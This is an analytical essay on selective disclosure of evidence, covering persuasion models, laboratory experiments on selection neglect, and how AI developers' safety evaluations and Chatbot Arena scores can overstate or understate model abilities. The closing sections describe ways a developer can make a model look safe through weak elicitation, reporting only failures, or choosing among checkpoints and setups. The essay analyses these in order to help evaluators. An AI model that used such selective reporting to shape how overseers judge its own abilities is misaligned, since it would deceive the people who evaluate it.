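In Henry's model, the receiver can work out how much research to expect because the sender fixes the amount in advance. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, questions whether the sender would stick to that amount. If a researcher plans ten tests and the first eight go so badly that the last two can't persuade anyone, he has no clear reason to run them when nobody is watching. If he instead decides after each result whether to continue, the number of tests depends on his results, and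 the receiver generally can't deduce how many he ran.

In Felgenhauer's model, an editor publishes a paper if its author shows one positive result. Let the author's claim be equally likely to be true or false, and let each test give the correct answer with probability 0.8. Publishing a true claim is worth 1 to the author and publishing a false one is worth 0.7, since he somewhat dislikes being wrong. He tests until he gets a positive result or decides that another attempt isn't worth the cost. If he is willing to run at most *T* tests, the correct belief in the claim after a positive result is

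(1 − 0.2^*T*) / [(1 − 0.2^*T*) + (1 − 0.8^*T*)].

Each failure makes the claim look less likely to be true, and so makes another attempt less attractive. How soon he gives up depends on the cost:

| Cost of each test | Most tests the author will run | Correct belief after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Below 0.14 | No limit | 0.50 |

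The last row follows from the incentives of an author who is certain that his claim is false. His next test has a 0.2 chance of a positive result, and a positive result is worth 0.7 to him, so he will pay up to 0.14 for the test. If tests cost less than that, every author keeps testing until he gets a positive result, so the result gives no information about whether his claim is true.

The editor could respond by asking for more positive results. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic private experimentation*, found that if each test is accurate enough, a sender can persuade a decision maker by showing her enough favorable results, even though she can't see his other tests. But if he can show her only a limited number of results, he can't persuade her when he has too much at stake.

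Suppose each test is right 80% of the time and costs 0.01, and publication is worth 1 to the author whether or not the claim is true. Each positive result then takes 1.25 tests on average if the claim is true and 5 if it is false. If the editor asks for ten positive results, an author with a false claim can expect to spend 0.50 getting them, so he will never give up and the ten results are worthless as evidence. If she asks for thirty, an author who knows his claim is false would expect to spend 1.50 and wouldn't start, while one with a true claim would expect to spend about 0.38. Thirty positive results are therefore informative, but only to an editor who has time to check them all.

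When automated AI safety tests cost a developer almost nothing compared with the value of a favorable decision, a short list of passes is very weak evidence of safety. A reader may be unable to absorb a list long enough to be convincing.

### The commitment payoff

A sender whom nobody trusts might prefer to commit in advance to running one public test of its own design and reporting the result, whatever it is. Its commitment payoff is what it would get if it could do so. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced this benchmark in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion.

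*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, by Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, gives an example with two states and three actions, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The actions might be a regulator refusing a system, allowing a limited release and allowing a full release. The regulator refuses if the chance that the system is safe is below 1/3, allows a full release if it is at least 2/3, and allows a limited release in between.

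Suppose 30% of systems are safe. Without evidence, the regulator refuses release. If the developer always proved whether each system was safe, it would get 3 for safe systems and 0 for unsafe ones, or 0.9 on average. It can do better with a lenient test that every safe system passes and that unsafe systems pass six times out of seven. Then 90% of systems pass, and a pass raises the chance of safety to 1/3, just enough for a limited release. The developer's average payoff is 1.8, and no other test gives it more.

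This test is no use to the regulator, because after a pass the regulator is indifferent between refusing and allowing a limited release. The developer designed the test to persuade and made it only as informative as that required.

The test works only if the regulator believes that the developer hasn't run others. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, compared public tests with costly private ones when the sender can design each test and choose which results to show. In every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both sides, private testing persuades the receiver less often than public testing but gives her better information. Her decisions also improve as the sender's stakes rise. A sender with more to gain is more tempted to try again after a failure, so he has to offer stronger evidence to be believed.

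### Using up the remaining tests

Dai and colleagues let the sender run one public test, followed by private tests that cost nothing. After choosing the public test, the sender learns how many private tests it can run. It can disclose any of the private results. A drug company is in a similar position if it registers one trial publicly and can then run others without registering them.

If the regulator knows the developer's capacity, the developer can prove that it is hiding nothing. Suppose the developer has passed the public test and can run exactly one more. It runs a blank test, such as a coin toss, and shows the outcome. The outcome reveals nothing about safety, but it proves that the developer didn't run a real test and hide a failure, because that would have used up its last test. Dai and colleagues prove that a sender with known capacity gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

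Blank tests don't help if the regulator is unsure how many tests the developer could have run.

Now suppose the developer has the capacity to run either zero or one more test, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The system passes the lenient public test, and the regulator is ready to allow a limited release. A developer with one more test can use it to find out for certain whether the system is safe. If the system is safe, the developer shows the proof and gets a full release. If it isn't, the developer says nothing and still expects the limited release.

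But the regulator can anticipate this. When a developer reports one pass and nothing else, the regulator has to allow for the possibility that the developer has found out its system is unsafe. Among systems with only one pass reported, the safe ones are those whose developers couldn't test again, and they make up 15% of all systems. The unsafe ones make up 60%. The chance that such a system is safe is therefore 0.15/0.75, or 0.2, so the regulator refuses them all, including those whose developers couldn't run a second test.

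By Dai and colleagues' formula, the developer's average payoff in its best equilibrium is 1.575, compared with the commitment payoff of 1.8. The developer makes the public test harder, so that unsafe systems pass 54% of the time instead of 86%. Taken at face value, a pass puts the chance that the system is safe at 0.44. If the developer has a second test, it chooses one that safe systems always pass and unsafe systems pass 40% of the time, and it shows the result only if the system passes. A second pass raises the chance of safety to 2/3 and earns a full release. If the developer shows nothing more, the regulator lowers its estimate from 0.44 to 1/3 and allows a limited release.

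In this equilibrium, developers with a second test average 1.8 and those without one average 1.35, so the whole loss falls on developers without a second test. The regulator is better off than it is with the lenient test, because a second pass gives it good reason to allow a release.

### When suspicion matters

Suspicion is harmful here because the lenient test leaves the regulator at a belief of 1/3, and the developer would get a better outcome with proof of safety. Dai and colleagues call such a belief non-credible because the receiver has reason to think the sender would keep looking for evidence. In the example, every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible. At 2/3 or above, the developer already has a full release and can't gain from more evidence.

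Suppose that the sender always wants a higher action and that better states make the receiver favor higher actions. The sender can then get its commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about the sender's testing capacity, if and only if its best public test never leads to a non-credible belief. A developer facing a regulator that can only approve or reject meets this condition, because approval is the developer's best outcome. Intermediate outcomes such as a limited release cause problems because the developer could still gain by testing again.

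If the receiver is almost certain of the sender's capacity, there is an equilibrium in which the sender gets nearly its commitment payoff. Such an equilibrium may not exist when many levels of capacity are each reasonably likely. To see why, suppose every developer in the example came close to the commitment outcome. A developer with capacity for five tests could copy one with capacity for four, use its fifth test to find out whether the system is safe, and show the result only if it is. This would raise its payoff from 2 to 3 for the 30% of systems that are safe, so each extra test would add at least about 0.3 to the payoff on average. Since no developer can get more than 3, payoffs can't keep rising this way for much more than ten levels of capacity.

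Other equilibria are much worse for the sender. If the receiver thinks that any capacity is possible, however unlikely, one such equilibrium always exists, in which the sender reveals the state completely in its public test. If the sender showed anything else, the receiver could suspect it of hiding one more result and assume the worst, and no number of blank tests could rule out a hidden result. The developer would then get only 0.9. An earlier version of *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* shows that the main results still hold if each extra test has a small cost.

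### Making up for selection with a harder test

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a conclusion more favorable to the sender. They find that the sender can get its full commitment payoff under fairly general conditions, even though the receiver doesn't know the sender's capacity for running tests. In their model, the sender designs all its tests in private, with no public test, runs as many as its capacity allows, and shows whichever results it likes.

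In the paper's main example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it only if she thinks it has at least a 3/4 chance of being good. If the seller could commit to one public test, it would choose one that good products always pass and bad products pass a third of the time. Two-thirds of products would pass, and a product that passed would have exactly a 3/4 chance of being good.

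Without commitment, the seller might repeat this test until it got a pass, and the buyer would stop trusting it. Suppose that after each test there is a probability *r* that the seller can't run another, and let *r* be 0.5. It can then run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. The seller chooses a harder test, which good products still always pass but bad products pass with probability *r*/(*r* + 2), or 0.2. It repeats the test as often as it can and shows a pass if it has one. The probability that a bad product fails every time is

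(0.5)(0.8) + (0.5)²(0.8)² + (0.5)³(0.8)³ + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 2/3.

A bad product therefore has a pass to show a third of the time, as with the public test. If the buyer took a pass on the harder test at face value, she would put the chance that the product is good at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. She allows for the hidden attempts and puts it at 0.75, so she adopts, and the seller gets its commitment payoff.

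The discount depends on how many tests the buyer thinks the seller could have run. If *r* is 0.1, the seller can run ten tests on average and needs a test that bad products pass less than 5% of the time. The face value of a pass is then 0.95, and the buyer's belief is again 0.75. A seller may therefore need an impressive-looking result simply because buyers expect it to have run many tests.

In this example, the seller can get the commitment payoff only if it can always run at least one test. That payoff requires buyers to adopt every good product, and a seller with no tests has no evidence that its product is good. If a tenth of sellers can't test at all, a seller's highest possible average payoff falls from 0.67 to 0.60. Arieli and Stewart show that a small chance of having no tests does no harm in other settings, where the sender's commitment policy sometimes leads to the sender's worst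 outcome even in the good state.

### Why the two papers disagree

The public first test doesn't explain why the models reach different conclusions, though it is the most visible difference between them. It simplifies the sender's task, since the sender can run its best test openly instead of designing a harder one to allow for selection. But Dai and colleagues find that even without a public test, suspicion can still deprive the sender of its commitment payoff, as long as the sender can always run at least one private test.

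The disagreement is about what the receiver may believe when she sees evidence she didn't expect anyone to show. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem doesn't restrict these beliefs. Applied to the regulator with three options, it implies an equilibrium in which the developer gets 1.8. In that equilibrium, the regulator expects results from one particular test and treats anything else as a sign that the system is unsafe. A developer that used a spare test to prove its system safe would gain nothing by showing the proof, so it has no reason to look for one.

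Dai and colleagues rule this out by requiring the receiver to assign zero probability to any state that the evidence excludes. The regulator must then believe proof of safety even if it did not expect to see any. This is the more reasonable requirement when a conclusive test exists.

The case is less clear when every test leaves some doubt. Arieli and Stewart note that the requirement to respect conclusive evidence then has no effect, because no result rules out any state. They also argue that an unexpected test can change what the receiver believes about the sender's capacity, and so about what it might be hiding. This is plausible for a moderately good result on an unfamiliar test, which could be the best of many attempts, but less so for a result that an unsafe system would almost never produce.

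The papers agree about yes-or-no decisions. Arieli and Stewart add a version of their theorem in which the receiver must respect conclusive evidence. When the sender wants the same thing in every state, the condition this version needs is equivalent to having no non-credible beliefs. The product example meets this condition because the buyer can only adopt or decline.

### When the sender must disclose all earlier tests

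The sender in these models can hide any private result. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, worked out which tests a sender will choose if it can hide only the latest results.

In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise from a dean who thinks there is a 20% chance that his research is good. She gives a small raise, worth 1 to him, if she thinks the chance is at least 40%, and a big raise, worth 1.2, if she thinks it is at least 80%. Under his best public test, good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. His research then passes half the time, and a pass raises her belief to exactly 40%, which gets him the small raise. His average payoff is 0.5.

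The researcher could privately run this test and, after a pass, find out for certain whether his research is good. If it is, he adds the proof to his report and gets the big raise. If it isn't, he reports only the first test. The dean therefore can't take the first pass at face value. Blank tests wouldn't reassure her, because he can run as many tests as he likes.

The professor chooses a test that bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass raises the dean's belief to 80%, which earns the professor the big raise and leaves him nothing to gain from further tests. Trying again after a failure wouldn't help him either, because only bad research fails and he would have to include the failure with any later result. He now gets a big raise 25% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.30. The rule about earlier tests and the professor's own interest make a single pass believable, but only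 because the test is much harder than the one he would have chosen in public.

### Whether the receiver should watch

A receiver may not always want to see how much testing a sender does. Knowing *N* made her better informed when either one test or ten had already taken place. But if the sender is still deciding whether to test, observing its testing can remove its reason to test, as it did for the developer with one easy test.

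Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, find the same effect when the sender can choose any kind of evidence and more precise evidence costs more. The sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate of quality, and the sender pays a fee to have a finding certified. The sender gathers no evidence if the receiver can watch, so she learns nothing. If she can't watch, the sender looks for good news as long as evidence is cheap enough and the fee is moderate. Secrecy never leaves the receiver worse off, and she is better off whenever it leads the sender to learn something.

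The sender gathers only crude evidence. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the certification fee is 0.2. When evidence costs almost nothing, the sender finds out only whether quality is above 0.4. If so, it pays for certification and the receiver estimates quality at 0.7; otherwise it stays silent and she estimates 0.2. Finding out the exact quality would cost very little more, but the extra detail wouldn't raise the receiver's estimate on average.

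The receiver does worst when certification is free. It would then assume the worst of a silent sender, so the sender could no longer profit by hiding bad news and would have no reason to pay for evidence. The sender would learn nothing and have the certifier confirm that its best estimate was the average. This depends on a certifier who can vouch for the sender's overall estimate, so that a sender who knows nothing can prove it. The developer with one easy test could only show a test result, so it could not prove that it hadn't tested, and it did test even though disclosure was free.

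Public testing can also fail when the receiver has to pay to check how the sender designed its test. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, finds that in this case, if the sender can design any test, only private testing can persuade the receiver.

These results suggest that making testing visible, for instance by requiring developers to register their tests, could reduce the amount of testing. A developer that would rather not know the results, perhaps because it fears liability for what it finds, can comply with such a rule by running fewer tests. This risk is greatest when testing is optional and the developer is not penalized for having no results. If the receiver refuses every untested system, the developer has to run some test even when the receiver can observe its testing. But if the developer can design the test, it may choose one as uninformative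 as the lenient test in the three-action example.

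## Whether people discount selected evidence: laboratory experiments

In the models so far, senders act on how suspicious they expect the receiver to be. The developer with one easy test ran it only because the receiver would have taken silence as a sign of failure. If real receivers are less suspicious than those in the models, a sender can gain by hiding bad results or showing only its best ones. Experiments can measure how suspicious receivers are, because the experimenter knows everything the sender held and can work out what the receiver should have concluded.

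Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a simple game where a sender chooses whether to disclose private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

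A sender who can choose among many results doesn't need to stay silent. Farina and colleagues designed an experiment to compare the mistakes people make about missing results with those they make about selected ones.

### The urn experiment

The state is the color of an urn, which is red or yellow with equal probability. Each urn holds balls marked A, B, C or D, in the proportions given earlier for the good and bad states. 45% of the balls in the red urn are marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender sees the urn's color and the letters on *N* randomly drawn balls, and can show the receiver up to *K* of them. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red.

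A sender earned one point for each percentage point of the receiver's guess, whatever the color of the urn. A receiver won either 100 points or nothing, and a more accurate guess gave a better chance of winning. Under this rule, it was best for receivers to state what they believed. A hundred points were worth $1.20 to a sender and $0.90 to a receiver.

In 2023, 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University took part. Each played one of six versions of the game, in which *K* was 1 or 3 and *N* was *K*, 10 or 50. Everyone knew both numbers. Subjects kept the same role for 30 rounds and played each round with a random partner. After every round, both players saw the urn's color, all the balls the sender had held, the message, the guess and the payoffs. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when subjects had had time to learn the game.

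### What senders showed

When *N* equaled *K*, senders showed 66% of the balls they could when they had one and 63% when they had three. In theory, a sender can hide a D, because the receiver should treat a blank as a D anyway. But if senders had hidden only Ds, they would have shown 78% and 73%, so some also hid better balls.

This kind of hiding nearly disappeared when senders had more to choose from. With 10 or 50 balls, they filled at least 95% of the available space in every version, and they filled it with better letters. Farina and colleagues scored the letters like school grades, from 4 for an A to 1 for a D or a blank, and averaged the scores. When senders could show one ball, the average rose from 2.31 with a pool of one to 3.63 with a pool of ten. When they could show three, it rose from 2.27 with a pool of three to 3.24 with ten and 3.54 with fifty.

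Senders were still less selective than the theory predicts. Those who held fifty balls and could show only one should have shown an A almost every time, for an average of 4.00, but the average was 3.61. Across all six versions, 24% of senders matched the theory exactly in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56% did so in at least 80% of them.

Part of the shortfall came from a minority of senders whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse. When the urn was red, these senders showed their best balls like everyone else. When it was yellow, they held back their good balls and often showed their worst. They could not have lied, because every ball was real, but they seemed unwilling to make a yellow urn look red. Farina and colleagues identified this group with an algorithm that sorts senders by behavior, and it still appeared when they changed the number of groups or the rounds they used.

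Among senders who could show three balls, 9% were deception-averse when the pool held ten balls and 17% when it held fifty. They earned less per round than senders who played close to the theory: 28 points (about 34 cents) less with the pool of ten and 14 points (about 17 cents) less with the pool of fifty. These sums are small, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would be as scrupulous with a product launch at stake.

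### How receivers responded

Receivers became more skeptical as the pool grew. In the versions where senders could show one ball, the average guess after an A was 0.82 when the sender had only that ball and 0.64 when the sender had fifty. With only one ball, 0.82 is exactly right, since 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) is 0.82. If every sender with fifty balls picked the best one, an A would be almost worthless as evidence and the right guess would be 0.50. Deception-averse senders made an A somewhat more informative than that, but guesses in the fifty-ball version were still 10 percentage points too high on average, given how senders actually behaved.

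Farina and colleagues also compared messages with the same average grade across pools of different sizes. When a message had room for one ball, receivers guessed 17 points lower if the pool held fifty balls instead of one, but they should have guessed 26 points lower. When it had room for three, they guessed 28 points lower if the pool held fifty instead of three, but they should have guessed 43 points lower. In both cases, they made about two-thirds of the necessary correction.

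They also gave too little weight to how many grades a sender showed. Three As from a pool of ten are much better evidence than one A. For messages with the same average grade, guesses should have been about 18 points higher when senders could show three of the ten balls instead of one, but they were only 8 points higher.

To separate senders' behavior from receivers' mistakes, Farina and colleagues measured informativeness in two ways. The informativeness of what senders sent is the correlation between the state and the guesses of an ideal receiver who knows how senders in that version behave. The informativeness of what receivers absorbed is the correlation between the state and their actual guesses. The predictions below are for the balls that subjects actually drew, so they differ slightly from those given earlier.

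| Most balls the sender can show (*K*) | Balls the sender holds (*N*) | Predicted | Sent | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With room for three balls, the theory predicts that receivers should learn more when the pool grows from three to ten. Senders conveyed more information, from 0.73 to 0.82, but receivers learned little more, and their increase from 0.59 to 0.62 was not statistically significant. The benefit of a larger pool depends on receivers treating a mediocre best result as a bad sign, and these receivers did not do this well enough to benefit.

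With a pool of fifty, deception-averse senders made messages much more informative than predicted. When a message could show one ball, receivers absorbed 0.23, more than the 0.06 they would have learned from fully selective senders. When it could show three, they absorbed 0.15, although the messages conveyed 0.39. Being able to show more balls therefore did not help receivers when the pool was fifty, but with a pool of ten it raised what they absorbed from 0.26 to 0.62.

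### Why selection does more damage in total

Receivers guessed too high by similar amounts when a result was missing and when it was selected. The average guess was 9.9 points too high when a sender with one ball showed nothing, and 10.1 points too high when a sender with fifty balls showed one. It was only 5.0 points too high when a sender with one ball showed it.

The total differs because selected results are much more common than missing ones. Senders with one ball hid it 34% of the time, so the average error in that version, using less rounded figures, was

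0.34 × 9.89 + 0.66 × 4.95 = 6.6 points.

With a pool of fifty, almost every message was selected, and the average error was 10.0 points. When messages had room for three balls, the average error rose from 5.2 points with a pool of three to 12.1 with a pool of fifty. With a pool of ten, it was also 5.2 points, and an increase over the pool of three appears only when Farina and colleagues compare messages with the same average grade.

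A receiver whose guesses are all too high by the same amount can still tell good senders from bad ones, so these errors don't directly measure how much information was lost. When senders could send only one ball, the gap between the information they sent and the information receivers absorbed was about the same for every pool size. When they could send three, the gap grew from 0.14 to 0.24 as the pool grew from three balls to fifty.

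Both mistakes could arise because some receivers take everything at face value. These receivers learn nothing from a blank and treat a selected A as if it had been drawn at random. Farina and colleagues show that the pattern fits a population in which some receivers do this and the rest reason correctly.

Farina and colleagues also simulated a rule that forces every sender to show the ball in the version with one ball. In the simulation, informativeness was 0.32 without the rule. With the rule, it stayed at 0.32 if receivers reacted to each letter as before, and rose to 0.34 if their guesses became correct on average but were as scattered as before.

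Forcing senders to show more evidence brings only a small gain because some of them withheld evidence to avoid misleading anyone. A deception-averse sender with a yellow urn might withhold an A because it would make the urn look red. Forcing that sender to show it is misleading, which roughly cancels the benefit of exposing senders who hide bad balls. With a pool of 10 or 50, requiring senders to fill the available space would change almost nothing because they already do.

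### Results that do not come to mind

Selection neglect means treating selected evidence as if it were a random sample. People might do this because they misjudge the sender's motives, find the correction too hard, or never think about the results they can't see. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) reports a series of experiments at the University of Bonn designed to separate the last two explanations. Enke removed the sender's motives as an explanation by replacing the sender with a computer that followed a published rule.

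The computer draws six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, each equally likely on every draw. The participant estimates their average and earns more for a more accurate estimate. After seeing one of the six numbers, the participant guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there are fewer than three of these, it adds randomly chosen numbers from the other side to make three.

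In one task, a participant who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate is (520 + 140)/6, or 110. Someone who forgets the missing numbers and averages the visible ones gets 130. The 74 participants who faced this problem estimated 119 on average. Another 38 participants saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and they estimated 110 on average.

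Enke put answers to all eight tasks on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. Participants averaged about 0.5, but few of them made half the correction. About 60% were closest either to the correct rule or to ignoring the missing numbers completely. Individual answers were noisy, and only about half of participants were consistent enough to count as having a stable rule. Of those, 87% followed exactly one of these two rules.

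Difficulty with the arithmetic does not seem to be the main reason people fail to correct for selection. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of numbers known to be above 100, or below it, almost 80% answered correctly. In another version, the computer chose at random which four of eight numbers to show, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants only had to count each hidden number as 100, yet about as many people averaged only the numbers they saw as when the numbers were selected.

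Enke added one sentence to the instructions and the screen, reminding participants to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown. This reduced the average on the neglect scale from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

Making the visible numbers more complicated increased neglect of the missing ones. In two further versions, every number below 100 was a 70, so anyone who had guessed "above" knew exactly what was missing. The numbers above 100 were all 130 in the simple version and took six different values, such as 104 and 148, in the complex one. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex version, although the missing numbers were no harder to work out. Enke attributes this to people having less attention left for the missing numbers when they are busy with the visible ones. If he is right, a report full of detailed results could make readers less likely to ask what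 it omits.

### Choosing where to run the trial

A sender can also select evidence by choosing where to collect it. Results from ten sites chosen by the company behind Opower, an energy-conservation program, substantially overstated how well the program worked at the next 101 sites. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) cites this case and reports an experiment on the problem, run in Montreal.

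A project consists of two bins, each containing either 50 red balls or 50 blue balls with equal probability. The project is worth one point for each red ball, for a total of 0, 50 or 100 points. A researcher chooses one bin to open, and an evaluator sees the color of its balls. The evaluator can implement the project and receive its value, or reject it and keep a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earns 100 points if the evaluator implements the project and nothing otherwise.

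In the first 30 rounds, researchers chose a bin without any information. In the next 30, they privately learned the color of one bin before choosing. A researcher who wants approval should open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue. Researchers did this 83.9% of the time, and a third of them did it in every round.

When researchers use this strategy, evaluators see a red bin whenever at least one of the two is red, which happens three times in four. After a red bin, the project is worth 66.7 points on average, compared with 75 if the researcher chose blindly. After a blue bin, it is worth nothing because both bins must be blue, compared with an average of 25 after a blind choice. An evaluator who can keep 70 points by rejecting the project should therefore accept after a red bin in the first part and reject in the second. An evaluator who can keep only 10 should accept after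 a blue bin in the first part and reject in the second.

Evaluators changed their decisions much less than this. Degan and colleagues report how often they implemented the project in the two cases where the correct decision changes:

| Case | Researcher has no information | Researcher can select | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bin, evaluator can keep 70 | 51% | 46% | Accept, then reject |
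| Blue bin, evaluator can keep 10 | 60% | 43% | Accept, then reject |

Neither change was statistically significant, though these sessions had only 18 evaluators. Another 18 evaluators faced a computer that always used the selective strategy. Their acceptance rates fell more, from 65% to 46% in the first case and from 88% to 37% in the second, and both changes were significant.

Degan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about a human researcher's strategy may explain part of the difference. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups behaved similarly once selection was possible and differed more in the first part, when the choice of bin was uninformative no matter who made it. In addition, all the evaluators who faced the computer came from a single session.

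Because evaluators adjusted too little, selection helped researchers in a case where it should have hurt them. When evaluators could keep 70 points, selection should have lowered researchers' chance of approval from 50% to zero. The chance calculated from people's actual behavior rose from 29% to 34%.

Selective disclosure raised evaluators' expected earnings from 54.2 to 57.3 points when they could keep 40, and lowered them from 69.9 to 68.4 when they could keep 70. An evaluator who can keep 40 wants any project with at least one red bin, and a selective researcher shows red in exactly those cases. The gain agrees with the theoretical finding that selection can help a receiver, and it occurred even though evaluators did not fully allow for the selection. *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), apparently the published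 version of the study, draws the same conclusions about researchers and evaluators.

### Unknown pools, feedback and professional readers

In these experiments, the people judging selected evidence knew how large the pool was, so the results don't show how people respond when they don't know *N*.

Neglect would probably be more common if readers didn't know *N*. Enke's participants knew that there were six numbers and knew the rule for hiding them, yet many forgot the hidden ones until a sentence on the screen reminded them. A reader who doesn't know how many results exist has even less reason to think of the hidden ones. But readers who suspect selection may overestimate *N* and distrust a sender who has shown everything. Because these two errors are in opposite directions, average guesses could be closer to the truth than those in the urn experiment even if individual guesses were worse.

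Feedback seems to help people less with selected evidence than with a sender's silence. Enke gave some participants six practice tasks, after which they saw the true answer and what their error would have cost them, but they neglected selection as much as before. In the urn experiment, subjects saw every ball the sender had held after each round. Receivers grew more skeptical over the session in many versions, but their guesses were still too high in the second half. Receivers can learn little from a single round, because an A picked from fifty balls still comes from a red urn about half the time, so a trusting receiver is often right. More rounds might reduce the error further, but readers outside the laboratory rarely find out what a sender left out, so they usually have less to learn from than these students did.

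The effect of professional experience is harder to predict. A professional reviewer of test reports may know how many tests a developer usually runs and may ask about the missing ones out of habit, which would work like Enke's reminder. Participants with better school grades also showed less neglect. But a professional reads much more complicated evidence than four numbers on a screen, and complexity made neglect worse. Extra effort alone may not help much. Participants who took longer showed only slightly less neglect. Extrapolating from that relationship, a participant would need about four more minutes per task to go from full neglect to the correct answer, compared with an average task time of 48 seconds.

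The urn, number and bin experiments did not compare professionals with students, so they cannot show which of these effects is larger. Field evidence on withholding comes mainly from consumer markets. Farina and colleagues cite studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which sellers with real money at stake withheld more than the theory predicts. They also cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer, which found that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds. The fund study is evidence that professional senders disclose selectively, but it doesn't establish how well professional readers correct for this.

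## What AI developers test and what they publish

An AI developer is more like the sender with fifty balls than the sender with one. It tests many versions of its model in many ways, but the public sees only what it puts in the system card, the document that reports a model's test results at release. Readers rarely know *N*, and often can't tell what should count as one result.

### Where the hidden results come from

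A developer builds up a pool of possible results through choices that mostly look like ordinary engineering:

- It chooses which tests to run, and may try several that claim to measure the same ability.
- It chooses which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and later adjustments produce more.
- It chooses the setup, which includes the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, the time it gets and whether its safeguards are on.
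- It chooses how often to run each test, and whether to report the average run, the best run or a single attempt.
- It chooses among risk analyses. A staff survey and an experiment can give different answers to the same question about risk.
- It chooses which outsiders to invite, what to show them and whether they may publish their findings.

A developer that runs five tests on four checkpoints, with three setups and five runs of each, has 300 results, but a system card with one figure per test shows only five. Because the checkpoints are closely related, the 300 results give the developer fewer chances of a lucky score than 300 independent results would.

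Developers can select favorable results without being dishonest. An engineer who looks for a fault in the setup after a disappointing score, and stops looking once the score improves, has also picked one result from several.

### When a failure is the favorable result

A developer wants high scores when it is selling a model, but low scores when it is trying to show that the model can't help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It can get low scores by making only a weak attempt at elicitation, the term researchers use for drawing out a model's abilities.

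Suppose half of all models have some dangerous ability. A model with the ability shows it in any given setup with probability 0.4, independently of the other setups, and a model without it never does. If the developer tries one setup and the model doesn't show the ability, the probability that the model lacks it rises from 0.5 to 0.63. If the developer tries ten setups and reports that the model failed in all of them, the probability is 0.99. But if the developer tries ten setups and reports only one result, chosen because the model failed, the probability stays at 0.50, because almost every dangerous model fails at least once in ten setups.

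A developer that wants to show low risk has reason to leave out its model's successes, because a single success proves that the model has the ability being tested. A single failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The number of attempts matters in a similar way. A model that solves each task one time in ten will score about 10% with one attempt per task, but about 65% if a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds. Both figures are true, but the second is more relevant to misuse if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognize a success.

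Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected cases in which a change of method raised a score:

| Test | Developer's score | Other score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 on some AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR, an outside evaluator, ran the tasks its own way |
| A Meta model on one set of cybersecurity tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
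| Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind allowed several attempts instead of one |

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because too little is public for a systematic comparison. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and DeepMind recalculated its own figure. Stein-Perlman also thinks that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, although Meta's tests had not established that.

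None of the three cases shows that a developer held a worse result and hid it. A developer that never tries a strong setup, like a sender who designs a lenient test or prefers not to look, has no bad result to hide.

### Twenty-seven private entries

The best-measured case of a hidden pool of results comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which developers want high scores. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

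In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unannounced models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and counted the anonymous entries they could trace to each provider. They found 27 from Meta, all in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. They found no private entries from academic laboratories.

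A provider could see how each private entry scored and choose which version to release, and only the released version's score became public. *N* was therefore at least 27 for Meta, but the leaderboard displayed its public score in the same way as everyone else's.

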